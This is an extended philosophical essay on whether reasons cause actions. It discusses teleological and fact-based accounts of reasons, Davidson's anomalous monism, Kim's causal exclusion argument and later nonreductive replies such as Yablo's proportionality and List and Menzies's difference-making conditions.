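Sehon and Wilson explain an action by its purpose. In Sehon's *Teleology and Degrees of Freedom* (2008), a reason explanation cites the state of affairs towards which the agent was directing her behaviour. In the woman's case, this was a taxi stopping beside her. Sehon believes that these explanations, which philosophers call teleological, cannot be reduced to causal ones. He accepts that she has beliefs and desires. But according to *Teleological Realism*, Metapsychology's review of his earlier book, he thinks that they help us work out her goals and do not cause her behaviour, so he denies much more than Anscombe did.

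Wilson proposed that an action is intentional if and only if the agent does it in order to achieve something. As *Wilson's teleological alternative to causalism* points out, Davidson could accept this and analyse "in order to" as causation in the right way by beliefs and desires. To do more than restate the challenge, a teleologist must say what makes it true that someone raised her arm in order to stop a taxi and false that she raised it in order to ease her shoulder.

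Sehon's answer relies partly on counterfactuals, or claims about what would have happened if things had been different. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Free Will and Action Explanation*, a review of his 2016 book, lists three things he considers. The behaviour should be a suitable way of reaching the goal, given the agent's circumstances and what she knows. The goal should be of value to her. And if reaching it had required her to do something else, then other things being equal she would have done that instead. Suppose taxis in her city had stopped only for people who whistled, and she had known this. If her goal was to stop a taxi, she would have whistled instead of raising her arm. If it was to ease her shoulder, she would still have raised her arm. On a related test of Anscombe's, someone can't raise her arm with the intention of stopping a taxi while calmly accepting that this will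 not stop one.

This test is better than asking what would have happened without the reason. Fritts, in *Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations*, also tries to connect reasons with what people do without treating reasons as causes. According to Capraru, she proposes that someone acts for a reason when they would not have acted without it. Fritts considers a shopper who visits an egg stand because she has a crush on the person running it, but who also plans to make omelettes. It seems that without the crush, she might still have gone for the eggs. Fritts replies that in the nearest situation without the crush, the shopper would stay at home, because something else would have to change for the omelettes to motivate her.

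Capraru has a better counterexample. A shopper goes to the supermarket for its Thursday discount on avocados. He is low on yogurt but hasn't thought about it. The discount is his reason for going, but if the supermarket had cancelled it, he would have consulted his checklist, seen that he needed yogurt and gone anyway. Sehon's test gives the right answer here. If a greengrocer had been offering the discount instead, the shopper would have gone there. If the greengrocer had sold yogurt and the supermarket hadn't, he would still have gone to the supermarket, since he hadn't thought about yogurt.

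However, something can pass Sehon's counterfactual test without anyone acting for a reason. Nora Grigore discusses Arthur Collins's account of purpose, on which an activity has a purpose when it would compensate for actual or possible obstacles. Collins applied this to homeostasis as well as to human action. A body sweats in the heat and shivers in the cold to keep its temperature steady, but sweating isn't something a person does for a reason. Sehon's requirement that the goal be of value to the agent does not obviously exclude this case, since a steady temperature is good for everyone. The surgeon who moves a patient's arm by reading the patient's intentions off a monitor is also a problem. The arm would go wherever the patient's goal required, yet it is doubtful that the patient is moving it. Löhrer (2006), in *Abweichende Kausalketten, abwegige Handlungsverläufe und die Rückkehr teleologischer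 Handlungserklärungen*, concluded that the two sides had reached a stalemate, because causalists could not say what makes a causal chain deviant and teleologists had difficulty with counterfactuals.

Whether the test tacitly relies on causation depends on what causation is. If the woman had believed that taxis stopped only for whistles, she would have whistled, so her action depends on her belief. On some accounts of causation, that dependence is enough to make her belief a cause. Sehon therefore needs a more demanding account, on which a cause does something more to bring about its effect.

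### Reasons as facts

Jonathan Dancy and Maria Alvarez deny that the woman's reason was a state of her mind. They hold that her reason was that a taxi was coming and was free. Alvarez, in *Reasons and the ambiguity of ‘belief’*, calls the view they reject the psychological conception. The ambiguity is that a person's "belief" can be either her believing something or what she believes. So when we say that the woman's belief was her reason, we may mean only that what she believed was her reason.

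According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alvarez holds that the facts that favour actions are true propositions. Dancy objects that propositions are abstract, whereas reasons are ways the world is. Reasons of either kind seem unlikely to be causes, but neither philosopher has to deny that the woman's believing something caused her arm to rise. They deny only that this mental state was her reason.

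The view is hardest to defend when the agent is mistaken. In *Reasons for Action*, Pamela Hieronymi (2011) imagines that Erin leaves a room because she thinks a meeting is over, when it isn't. Dancy holds that the meeting's being over explains why she left, and he accepts that something that is not the case can explain an action. Hieronymi finds this unacceptable, because a falsehood cannot explain why anything happened. One could avoid the problem by saying that Erin's belief explains why she left, as Othello's false belief explains why he killed Desdemona. But if we give a psychological explanation when she is wrong, we may be inclined to give the same one when she is right. The end of the meeting would then no longer explain why she left, which is the result Dancy's view is meant to avoid.

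We could also keep the meeting in the explanation by treating "Why did Erin leave?" as a quite different kind of question from "Why did the engine fail?". On this view, we would be asking what there was to be said for leaving from Erin's point of view, and the answer is that the meeting was over. Adding "she thought" only makes clear whose point of view we are describing, and it doesn't matter that she was wrong. Hieronymi has some sympathy with this view, but she points out that it is just the kind of view Davidson challenged. From Erin's point of view, there may have been many things to be said for leaving that had nothing to do with why she left.

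Taking reasons to be facts therefore doesn't answer the challenge by itself. The facts that a taxi was coming and that her shoulder would feel better both favour raising her arm, and we still need to know which one she acted on. Dancy writes that an explanation succeeds to the extent that it lets us see how the agent might have taken certain features of an action as good reasons for it. But the woman might have taken the relief to her shoulder as a good reason too. Dancy's view avoids appealing to a cause only by leaving unexplained what makes one of these facts the reason she acted on. Some philosophers try to explain this by accepting that the "because" in such explanations is causal, while still denying that the reason itself is a cause.

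The counterfactuals suggest that they are right to bring her mental states back into the explanation. She would keep her arm down if the taxi were free but its sign were broken, and she would raise it if the taxi were taken but its sign were lit. Her action follows her belief about the taxi, whether or not that belief is true. Dancy calls facts about an agent's psychology "enabling conditions", which have to hold for her reason to explain her action but are not part of the explanation. That distinction is possible, but it seems odd to leave her belief out of the explanation when it settles whether she raises her arm.

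### Reasons as what settles a question

Hieronymi wants to explain what actually happened using only truths, while still including the agent's own reason. She accepts that the explanation will mention the agent's psychology, but thinks Davidson mentions the wrong part of it. She quotes Thomas Nagel's worry that if beliefs and desires merely cause us to act, then "we don't really act for reasons at all". The climber who loses his grip illustrates the problem. What he believed and wanted counted in favour of letting go, but he never treated it as a reason to let go.

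Hieronymi begins by defining a reason as a consideration that bears on a question, or that someone takes to bear on one, rather than as something that counts in favour of an action. Explaining why Erin left involves two questions: Erin's question of whether to leave, and our question of how she came to leave. The answer to ours is that Erin took certain considerations to settle hers, in doing so came to intend to leave, and carried out that intention. This explanation is true even though the meeting wasn't really over, because Erin thought it was and took that to settle her question.

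This is a direct reply to Davidson. The woman settled the question of whether to raise her arm on the basis of the taxi, not her shoulder. Hieronymi doesn't say whether this explanation is causal. She allows that researchers might one day find causal processes in the mind or brain that amount to settling a question and acting on the answer, and she says that non-causalists could still accept her account if no such processes are found. She also thinks her account leaves no room for deviant causal chains, because settling the question, intending and acting are too closely connected.

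If the account avoids deviance, though, it does so by leaving a lot unexplained. A climber whose hold loosens because his intention to let go unnerves him has not carried out that intention, but Hieronymi doesn't say what carrying it out involves. Davidson's challenge can also come up again one step earlier, when the agent is making up her mind. Suppose the woman thought about both the taxi and her shoulder. What makes it true that only the taxi settled the question? We can find out by asking what would have reopened it. She would have had to think again if she had heard that the taxi was taken, but not if she had heard that the stretch would do her shoulder no good. But these counterfactuals also need an explanation, and a cause could supply one.

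Hieronymi admits that her account may be an analysis rather than a full explanation. She compares it with saying that Erin won a match by earning more points than her opponent. This isn't very informative, but any fuller explanation of the win has to be consistent with it. Causalists face a similar problem. *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* argues that when an agent has two reasons and acts on one, saying that this reason was the cause doesn't explain why she acted on it rather than the other. To explain that, causalists have to say that one reason was stronger, and non-causalists can say so too.

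### Why people so often do what they have reason to do

Capraru is a causalist but concedes that non-causalists have met Davidson's challenge, perhaps most simply in the work of Carl Ginet. Ginet holds that the reason for an action depends on an intention that accompanies the action, whether or not the intention causes it. The woman's reason for raising her arm is to stop a taxi because, as she raises it, she intends to stop one by doing so. Ginet rejects causalism only for free actions.

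Capraru then raises a different problem. People are more likely to do something when they have a reason to do it, and we can often predict what they will do by knowing their reasons. We should expect this if reasons cause actions, but it looks like an enormous coincidence if they don't.

Wilson considered it a fundamental fact about agency that someone with no objective will not even try to act. Capraru replies that this doesn't explain why the woman would probably have taken a bus instead if she had had a strong enough reason to. That isn't true by definition, since people sometimes put off urgent jobs. Nor does rationality seem to be a fundamental fact, because its return after a lapse can have an ordinary explanation. Capraru imagines sleeping badly and eating a whole pie meant for dinner guests, then behaving sensibly again the next day after more sleep.

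Sehon allows that each piece of goal-directed behaviour has a causal story behind it, but he denies that these stories share anything that physical science could describe. Capraru answers that cognitive science might still find a common pattern. Biologists can explain useful traits by natural selection without expecting physics to describe what all those traits have in common. Frederick Stoutland, in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, also disputes Sehon's assumption that everyday explanations of action would reduce to physical science if they were causal. Stoutland thinks that many of them are causal, but in a different sense from physicists' explanations.

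Another reply is that intentions cause actions, and that we form intentions in the light of our reasons. Capraru objects that "in the light of" is a metaphor, and that if it stands for causation, reasons are causes after all. This objection is less of a problem for someone who thinks reasons are facts. They can say that the woman's belief that a taxi was free caused her to intend to hail it, and that this intention caused her arm to rise, without saying that the reason itself, that the taxi was free, caused anything. Hieronymi could say much the same if settling a question turns out to be a causal process. Sehon cannot, because he denies that beliefs and desires cause behaviour. He can point to a physical cause each time the woman raises her arm, but he still has to explain why those causes so regularly raise it when she wants a taxi and sees one coming.

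## The view that mental states cause behaviour only if they are physical states

Physical causes regularly raise a woman's arm when she wants a taxi. One explanation is that her wanting a taxi is itself one of those physical causes. Philosophers who held this view in the 1950s and 1960s usually expected brain science to establish it by finding laws that connect each kind of mental state with a kind of brain state. In *Mental Events* (1970), however, Davidson denied that there could be exact laws of that sort, and he used their absence as a premise in an argument that mental events are physical events.

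### Anomalous monism

Davidson started from three principles. The first is that mental events sometimes have physical causes or effects. If someone sank the battleship *Bismarck*, for example, then perceptions, calculations and decisions helped to sink it. The second is that whenever one event causes another, a strict law, meaning one without exceptions, covers both. The third, the anomalism of the mental, is that there are no strict laws for predicting or explaining mental events. The three seem inconsistent. If a woman's desire for a taxi caused her arm to rise, the second principle requires a strict law covering the desire and the rising, but the third rules out strict laws about desires.

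Davidson bases his case for anomalism on how we find out what people think. Suppose we try to define believing that there is life on Mars as saying "Yes" when someone asks whether there is. This works only if the person understands English and means to answer the question, and every time we repair the definition, we have to mention a further mental state. We can't work out her beliefs one at a time, because what her behaviour shows about one belief depends on what else she believes and wants. So we have to look for an interpretation that makes her reasonably consistent overall, and revise it as we learn more.

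Davidson compared this with measuring length. Suppose stick A seems longer than stick B, B seems longer than C, and C seems longer than A. We would probably doubt our test, or suspect that the sticks were changing, because we can't make sense of length if such circles are possible. Davidson thought we also can't make sense of someone's having beliefs unless they are largely rational, and physics has no such requirement. He concluded that rough generalizations about brains and beliefs can be true and useful, but that nobody could sharpen them into strict laws and still be talking about beliefs. He argued for this last step only briefly, and admitted that nothing he could say about it deserved to be called a proof.

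Suppose the woman's desire did cause her arm to rise. A strict law then covers the two events, and it isn't a law about desires. Davidson held that it must be a physical law, because only physics could hope to describe everything that affects the events it deals with. Psychology can't, since things that aren't mental keep interfering. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone intends to raise her hand, but a lump of plaster falls from the ceiling and hits her on the head. So the woman's desire must have a physical description that brings it under the law, and an event with a physical description is a physical event. As with the hurricane on page 5, the same event can fall under a law under one description and not under another, so the three principles are consistent after all.

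Davidson called this view anomalous monism. It is monist because it holds that every event is physical, and anomalous because it holds that mental events, described as mental, fall under no strict laws. He added that the mental supervenes on the physical.

The argument establishes less than it seems to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* points out that Davidson had no real argument that only physical properties can appear in strict laws. In his later work he said that a strict law would have to cover the forces and matter in a region much larger than the person acting. He then claimed only that each mental event has some physical description, and the encyclopedia notes that an event could easily meet that condition. A thought that 2 + 2 = 4 would meet it just by occurring in the Milky Way. To show that the woman's desire is an event in her brain, we would need evidence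 about brains.

### Whether being mental makes any difference

Suppose a woman's desire is a brain event that caused her arm to rise. The law that covers the two events involves only physical properties. In the early 1980s Frederick Stoutland, Ted Honderich and Ernest Sosa objected that the desire therefore caused the movement only because of its physical properties. In an example from Dretske, a soprano sings the word "shatter" and a glass shatters because of the pitch of the sound, not the meaning of the word. If a desire's content is like the meaning of the soprano's word, then mental events have physical effects, but not because of their content.

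According to *The Debate on Mental Causation* (Marras 1997), Davidson seldom took part in the long debate that followed, but in 1993 he published a reply in a volume that also contained his critics' rejoinders. He denied that events cause things in virtue of their properties. On his view, one event simply causes another, and whether we call the cause mental or physical depends on how we describe it. On a sympathetic reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, asking whether a woman's desire raised her arm in virtue of being mental makes no more sense than asking whether it did so in virtue of being described in English or German.

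Kim, Sosa and Brian McLaughlin thought this missed the point. They agreed that mental events have physical effects, but asked whether the events have those effects because they are mental. The comparison with languages is also a poor one for Davidson, since we can translate English into German but he denied that anyone could translate talk of desires into physics. He could insist that the soprano's pitch only explains why the glass broke, and that her singing caused it to break, however we describe the singing. But causalists need the woman's desire for a taxi to explain why she raised her arm, so the same question would arise about explanation.

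Davidson also argued that even if properties do matter to causation, mental properties matter too. If two events differ mentally, then by supervenience they differ physically, and their physical differences affect what they cause. He concluded that mental properties make a difference because "they matter to the physical properties, and the physical properties matter to causal relations".

This gets the dependence backwards. If two identical screens show different faces, their pixels must differ, and that difference may make one screen give off slightly more heat than the other. It doesn't follow that showing one face rather than another heats the screen, because the pixels account for both the face and the heat. Davidson's supervenience was also of a weak kind, which holds in the actual world but might not have held under different laws of nature. That leaves open a world in which the woman's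 brain has all the same physical properties but she wants nothing. If strict laws require only physical properties, her arm could still go up in that world.

His last suggestion was that physical and mental explanations serve different interests. If a stranger asks the woman why she raised her arm and she describes her muscles contracting, the stranger will think she hasn't answered the question. That is true, but it doesn't explain how her desires could affect where her arm goes.

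### Kim's exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed the worry into an argument that doesn't depend on Davidson's views about laws. He argued against nonreductive physicalism, the view that mental properties depend wholly on physical properties but are not identical with them. The version below follows Marras and Yli-Vakkuri's reconstruction, in *The “Supervenience Argument”*, of the argument in Kim's *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005).

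Let M be the woman's desire for a taxi, and let P be the state of her brain on which it depends, which Kim calls its physical base. The desire seems to cause a further mental state, her intention to hail a taxi. Call the intention M\* and its physical base P\*. The argument begins with mental effects:

1. M causes M\*. (Kim assumes this in order to refute it.)
2. M\* has a physical base, P\*, which guarantees that M\* occurs. (Supervenience)
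3. So M causes P\*. (The principle that to cause a mental state, something must cause its physical base)

The next stage deals with physical effects:

4. M has a physical base too, namely P. (Supervenience)
5. P causes P\*. (The principle that whatever guarantees a cause of an event also causes that event)
6. M is not identical with P. (Irreducibility, the "nonreductive" part of nonreductive physicalism)
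7. M and P don't overdetermine P\*. (Overdetermination requires independent causes, and P guarantees M.)
8. So M and P can't both be causes of P\*. (The exclusion principle)
9. P is the cause, and M is not. (Causal completeness, which requires P\* to have a physical cause)
10. So M doesn't cause M\*. (If it did, it would cause P\*, as step 3 showed, and it doesn't.)

To show that the desire doesn't cause her arm to rise, we can let P\* be the rising of her arm and start at step 3, this time assuming that M causes P\*. If both stages work, a mental state that isn't a physical state causes neither movements nor other mental states.

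Kim defended the step from M\* to P\* with an idea from Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century theologian. Edwards believed that God recreates the whole world at every instant, and if so, nothing in the world a moment ago is responsible for what exists now. Kim thought that a physical base threatens earlier mental causes in a similar way. Once P\* occurs, the woman will have the intention whatever happened before, so it is unclear what her desire contributed unless it helped to cause P\*. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri see no tension between saying that the desire caused the intention and saying that P\* guaranteed it. The step is still plausible, because if thoughts depend on the brain as a picture depends on its pixels, it would be odd if one mental state could produce another without changing anything in the brain.

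Marras and Yli-Vakkuri also notice that this version doesn't need completeness, because step 5 already makes P a cause of P\*. In a second version, Kim uses completeness instead of step 5. P\* has a cause at some time, so it has a physical cause at that time, whether or not that physical cause is the base of M. This version is better because it doesn't require a principle about what guarantees what.

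Davidson could reject step 6. He agreed that being a desire for a taxi isn't a physical property, but he thought the desire itself was a physical event. Kim took an event to be an object's having a property at a time, so events that involve different properties are different events. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri argue that this assumption could rule out nonreductive physicalism by itself, in which case Kim can't fairly use it to refute the view. But Kim could restate the argument as one about properties, by asking whether the mental property or the physical one is responsible for the effect. Davidson rejected that question in 1993, but most nonreductive physicalists accept it.

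The argument therefore leaves four claims that each seem true but together seem inconsistent: mental properties are not physical properties, every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, mental states have physical effects, and a sufficient cause excludes others. Weslake (2024), in *Exclusion Excluded*, sets out a similar set and looks for a good reason to give up the claim about exclusion. Kim gave up the claim that mental properties are not physical. Whether he was right to do so depends largely on the evidence for causal completeness and the arguments for the exclusion principle.

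### The evidence for causal completeness

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* gives two kinds of evidence for causal completeness: conservation laws and the success of neuroscience. Its account of conservation laws draws on the work of David Papineau. Descartes thought that the total quantity of motion in the world, mass times speed, never changes. On this view, the mind could still change the direction of moving matter without changing its speed. Leibniz then showed that the conserved quantity includes direction. If a soul deflected even one particle in the brain, without a compensating change elsewhere, it would violate the conservation law. Leibniz concluded that minds have no effect on bodies.

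In Papineau's account, the question stayed open because Newton's physics put no limit on the kinds of force there might be, and many later physiologists believed in special forces found only in living or thinking things. In the nineteenth century Hermann von Helmholtz added the conservation of energy, which ruled out forces that create energy from nothing. But a mental force could obey this law too, if it stored energy and gave it back as a spring does. Papineau thinks twentieth-century physiology settled the question, because detailed studies of nerves and cells found ordinary chemical and electrical processes and no sign of special forces. He considers completeness "fully established".

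Conservation laws restrict what causes can do but don't guarantee completeness, the claim that every physical event has a physical cause, so most of the support for it has to come from physiology. The encyclopedia mentions that neuroscientists have found brain regions associated with emotion and perception, but that isn't very good evidence, because Descartes would also have expected the brain to be active when the mind is. Work on how nerve cells fire and muscles contract is much better evidence, because it shows that known physical causes are enough for each stage that scientists have examined closely. Nobody has traced every stage between wanting a taxi and raising an arm. Still, special forces in the brain would be surprising after so much research has found none, so it seems reasonable to accept completeness unless some are found.

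If physics is not deterministic, we can restate the thesis to say that physical causes fix the probability of each physical event. Both versions allow physical events to have other causes too. The movement of the woman's arm could have a complete set of physical causes and also a mental cause, unless something excludes the mental one.

### The arguments for the exclusion principle

Kim's principle is that no event has more than one sufficient cause at a given time unless it is a genuine case of overdetermination. The principle specifies a time because causes come in chains, and both an earlier and a later link can be sufficient for the effect. This version still allows the desire to be a cause without being a sufficient one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Kim rules this out with a stronger version, on which an event with a sufficient cause at a given time has no other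 cause at that time, even a partial one.

One argument for the principle is that it would be an enormous coincidence if two causes kept converging on the same effect. A house might burn down because someone dropped a match in the rubbish just as lightning struck the roof, but that rarely happens. If a woman's soul and her neurons were each enough to raise her arm, a similar coincidence would occur every time she raised it. Stephen Schiffer, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found it "hard to believe that God is such a bad engineer". This argument works well against someone who thinks that the soul is independent of the brain. It doesn't work against nonreductive physicalists, who believe that P guarantees M, because it is no coincidence that two things occur together if one guarantees the other. Kim relied on the same point when he denied that M and P overdetermine P\*.

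Another argument is that a sufficient physical cause leaves nothing for a mental cause to contribute. *Kim on Causal Exclusion 2* quotes Kim's 1989 claim that a full cause "appears to exclude other independent purported causes". If two porters each claim to have carried my suitcase upstairs alone, at least one of them is wrong. But when the woman's desire depends on the state of her brain, the two are not independent in this way. Kim's later principle drops the restriction to independent causes without much argument.

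Morris (2023), in *What's Wrong With Nonreductive Physicalism?*, notes that Kim once called the principle "virtually an analytic truth". Steinvör Árnadóttir and Tim Crane have a simple counterexample. When a hammer resting on soft clay makes a dent, both the hammer and its head cause the dent. The hammer and its head are not the same thing, yet nobody would call this overdetermination, so the principle isn't true by definition. But the example helps nonreductive physicalists less than it seems to, because the hammer makes the dent only by having a head that makes it, and the handle contributes nothing. If desires cause movements only in that way, the original worry about Davidson's theory remains.

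The word "work" also suggests that a cause has to produce its effect, perhaps by passing on energy. If so, it is easy to see why P would leave nothing for M to add. On some other accounts, an effect need only depend on its causes, so one effect could depend on both P and M. To avoid relying on a disputed theory of causation, Morris bases the principle on simplicity. If P is enough to raise the arm, we need not add M as a further cause.

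This is probably the best of the three arguments, but it supports a weaker conclusion. Simplicity gives us a reason not to believe in extra causes without evidence, but doesn't show that they are impossible. Nonreductive physicalists already believe in desires, and they think that everyday explanations of action are evidence that desires cause things. Simplicity also gives us no reason to say that the desire does nothing, because it would be just as simple to say that M and P are one cause with two names, which is what Kim said about desires.

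### Functional reduction

To avoid concluding that desires have no effects, Kim proposed to reduce them to physical states, first defining them by what they do. He would define a desire for a taxi as whatever state makes someone look out for taxis and, given suitable beliefs, try to stop one. Scientists can then investigate which state does this in human beings. If it is a certain neural state, a woman's wanting a taxi is nothing more than her being in that state. M is then identical with P, and the exclusion argument can't proceed beyond step 6. The brain event's being a desire for a taxi is also no longer an extra feature like the meaning of the soprano's word, because we call the event a desire for a taxi on the basis of its typical causes and effects.

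Anyone who accepts completeness and exclusion has good reason to want such a reduction, but it doesn't work for everything mental. Kim concluded that functional analysis can reduce all mental properties except the intrinsic features of conscious experience, such as what it is like to see red. If two drivers could respond to traffic lights and use the words "red" and "green" in the same way, even though one's experience of red lights was like the other's experience of green ones, then a definition in terms of causes and effects would leave out this difference. The exclusion argument would then apply to whatever the definition left out.

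Kim thought that the causal role of such experiences was "not entirely lost". A driver who couldn't tell red from green would behave differently, so perhaps a functional definition can include the differences between experiences, even if it can't include what each one is like. But Kim still has to give up a lot. If someone burns her hand on a pan, he can say that a state with the causal role of pain makes her pull it away, but not that the way the pain feels makes her do so.

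Multiple realization makes it hard to identify even beliefs and desires with physical states. If one physical state plays the role of pain in a person and another plays it in an octopus, pain can't be identical with both. The usual reply is to reduce pain species by species, identifying it with one physical state in humans and another in octopuses. The emergency telephone number is likewise 999 in Britain and 911 in the United States, and this difference doesn't show that it is something other than a number.

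The physical states that realize pain may also vary within a species. Beebee (2017) mentions that they might differ in one individual at different times. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jennie has believed since she was three that Cheerios are yummy, although her brain has changed a little since then. If such changes are only in detail, the different brain states may still belong to one neural kind. Otherwise, each person, and perhaps each moment, needs a separate reduction. These reductions would still identify each pain with a physical state that has effects, but they would reveal little about what the pains have in common.

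On Kim's view, as Morris explains it, a person and an octopus that are both in pain have in common only that the same functional description applies to them, and no further property of being in pain corresponds to that description. So both may pull away from something hot, and it may be true that each did so because it was in pain, but "in pain" picks out a different physical cause in each case. Anyone who thinks that they pulled away because of a shared property that isn't physical has to find a mistake in the exclusion argument.

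## The view that mental states cause behaviour without being reduced to brain states

Nonreductive physicalists usually dispute the exclusion principle, the claim that a sufficient physical cause leaves no room for a mental one. Many argue that something can be sufficient for an effect without being its cause, because it includes detail that made no difference. Stephen Yablo gave the best-known example in 1992. A pigeon called Sophie, trained to peck only at red targets, sees a scarlet target and pecks at it.

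### Causes in proportion to their effects

*Proportionality* (The Brains Blog, 2021) explains Yablo's view of a case in which Sophie, a pigeon trained to respond to red, pecks at a scarlet target. Yablo thought that the target's red colour caused her to peck and that its scarlet colour did not. The scarlet colour was enough to make her peck, since anything scarlet is red. But naming it as the cause suggests that she would have ignored a crimson target, when she would have pecked at that too. The exclusion principle seems to give the opposite answer, that the red colour did nothing if the scarlet colour was sufficient, which is odd given Sophie's training.

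Yablo holds that a cause should be proportional to its effect, including enough to bring the effect about and nothing the effect could have done without. *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* makes this precise with the notion of screening off. One candidate cause screens off another if the effect would still have occurred had the first occurred without the second. Red screens off scarlet, because Sophie would have pecked at a red target of another shade. Being brightly coloured doesn't screen off red, because she might have ignored a bright green target. So "red" is specific enough to account for the pecking without being more specific than necessary.

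Yablo applies the same test to a pain that makes him wince. If he would still have winced had the pain occurred with a slightly different brain state, then the pain screens off the brain state and is the better candidate for the cause. He also thinks that the pain is part of the brain state, in the way that Socrates's drinking the hemlock was part of his guzzling it. Guzzling is drinking in a particular way, and nobody thinks that the guzzling prevented the drinking from having effects.

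But the relation of red to scarlet may not be a good model for the relation of mind to brain. Scarlet is one way of being red, so nothing could be scarlet without being red, even if the laws of nature were different. Many physicalists, however, think that the brain guarantees the mind only in worlds like ours, because they don't want to say that dualism is logically impossible. *Crimson brain, red mind* adds that different shades of a colour must exclude one another. Nothing can be scarlet and crimson all over, but perhaps a creature could be in two physical states at once, each enough for pain. The paper also says that no property can be a specific version of two different general ones. No shade is both a red and a blue, but one brain state might realize both a desire for a taxi and a belief that one is coming.

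These differences weaken Yablo's explanation of why mental and physical causes don't compete, but they don't affect the screening-off test, which depends only on what would have happened in other circumstances. A more serious worry is that proportionality may be a feature of good explanations and not of causes. Saying that the scarlet colour made Sophie peck sounds more misleading than false. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* treats proportionality this way, as one of several virtues an explanation can have. If that is right, a woman's intention may be the best explanation of why she raised her arm, but Kim could still say that the exact state of her brain caused it to rise.

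### Two conditions for making a difference

To answer Kim, nonreductive physicalists need an account of causation itself. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, start from the idea that causes make a difference to their effects. They hold that a property F makes a difference to a property G if two conditions are met:

- F □→ G (if F were present, G would be present)
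- not-F □→ not-G (if F were absent, G would be absent)

We test the conditions by looking at situations relevantly similar to the actual one. Suppose a drug cures an illness at doses of 150 mg or more, but not at smaller doses. A patient takes exactly 150 mg and recovers. The cause can't be his taking more than 50 mg, because 100 mg wouldn't have cured him. It also can't be his taking exactly 150 mg, because he would have recovered on 200 mg. His taking at least 150 mg meets both conditions.

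In *The Causal Autonomy of the Special Sciences*, Menzies and List (2010) apply the account to a woman waving for a taxi. Suppose her brain could be in any of six states, N1 to N6. She intends to hail a taxi if it is in N1, N2, N3 or N4, but not if it is in N5 or N6. Her brain is actually in N1, and she waves.

Suppose that she would wave in any of the four states that realize the intention, but not in N5 or N6. Her intention then makes a difference to whether she waves, because she would wave if she had it, and if she lacked it she would be in N5 or N6 and wouldn't wave. She would also wave if she were in N1, but N1 doesn't make a difference, because if she weren't in it, she would probably be in a similar state such as N2, and would still intend to hail a taxi and would still wave. List and Menzies call this downwards exclusion, because the mental cause excludes the neural one.

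Now suppose that she would wave only in N1. If she had the intention, she might be in N2 and keep her arm down, so her intention no longer meets both conditions. N1 meets both, because she waves in N1 and in no other state. This is upwards exclusion, the kind Kim had in mind, and it would also occur with a pigeon trained to peck only at crimson.

Her intention and N1 can also both make a difference to whether she waves, so that neither excludes the other. This happens if, as before, she would wave only in N1, but N2, N3 and N4 are too far-fetched to count when we ask what she would do if she had the intention. List and Menzies prove that both causes make a difference only when the mental cause is realization-sensitive, meaning that she wouldn't have waved if a different state had realized her intention. If she would still have waved, the cause is realization-insensitive and excludes its own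 realizer. So whether the exclusion principle holds, and which cause is excluded, depends on how the woman's brain works.

List and Menzies's main real example comes from Richard Andersen's laboratory at Caltech, which recorded individual neurons in a part of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for things. A computer program used the recordings to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. It was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The recordings were of average firing rates, and neurons can fire in very different sequences but have the same average rate. List and Menzies infer that many firing patterns can realize the same intention, and that the intention caused the monkey to reach, not the particular pattern that realized it.

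They also argue that we expect causes to be insensitive to small changes. Shooting someone at point-blank range would kill him in almost any circumstances. David Lewis contrasted this with writing a reference that gets one candidate a job, so that another candidate moves to a distant city, marries someone she meets there and has descendants. Without the reference, those descendants would never have lived and so would never have died, but it sounds wrong to say the reference caused their deaths. This is good evidence about how people use the word "cause", but only research on brains can show whether intentions are insensitive to how the brain realizes them.

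### Whether physical causes are still complete

If N1 didn't cause the woman's arm to rise, it isn't clear what physical cause the movement had. Bermúdez and Cahen conclude in *Mental Causation and Exclusion* (2015) that downwards exclusion conflicts with causal completeness. They consider three replies and reject them all.

The boldest response is to accept that some movements have no physical cause. In *The Causal Closure Argument is No Threat to Non-Reductive Physicalism*, Menzies (2015) accepts that some physical effects have no physical cause that makes a difference to them. Bermúdez and Cahen object that the completeness of physics is the main reason for being a physicalist, so a physicalist can't reasonably give it up.

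A more cautious reply is that completeness requires only that every physical event have a sufficient physical condition, and N1 is sufficient for the waving. Menzies argues that sufficient conditions often aren't causes. A man who takes contraceptive pills is certain not to become pregnant, but the pills aren't the cause. Bermúdez and Cahen answer that completeness matters because it lets us explain every physical event without going outside physics. If the woman's intention explains why her arm rose, we have to go outside physics. If N1 explains it, we have to give up the idea that an event wouldn't have happened without the thing that explains it, because she would have waved without N1.

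The remaining reply is that mental causes are always realization-sensitive, so the intention and N1 are both causes. But then the woman would have kept her arm down if she had had the same intention but her brain had been even slightly different. Bermúdez and Cahen point out that this rules out multiple realization in any situation much like the actual one, and multiple realization was the main reason for denying that intentions are brain states.

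The cautious reply seems better than they allow. The physiological evidence for completeness supports the claim that physical conditions are enough for every movement, and downwards exclusion is consistent with that claim. Nothing outside the brain has to interfere with the woman's neurons. Her intention may explain her waving better than N1 does, but that claim is much less surprising than Descartes's.

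Menzies may also overlook a physical cause. In the monkeys, each intention went with a distinctive pattern of average firing rates, and an average firing rate is a physical property. The pattern would meet both conditions just as well as the intention does. The movement would then have a physical cause that was no more detailed than necessary, and completeness would not need to be revised. But Kim could reply that the intention is that pattern of average rates. To resist this, nonreductive physicalists have to show that the states that realize an intention have no such neural property in common. This is more plausible when the states occur in a person and an octopus than when they occur in the same monkey on two occasions.

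### Causes that are too specific

Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, objects that the two conditions allow causes that are too specific. Suppose scientists put a crimson disk and a blue disk in a box, take one out at random and show it to Sophie. They draw the crimson one, and she pecks. If the disk hadn't been crimson, it would have been the blue one, and she wouldn't have pecked. So the disk's being crimson meets both conditions, although she would have pecked at any shade of red.

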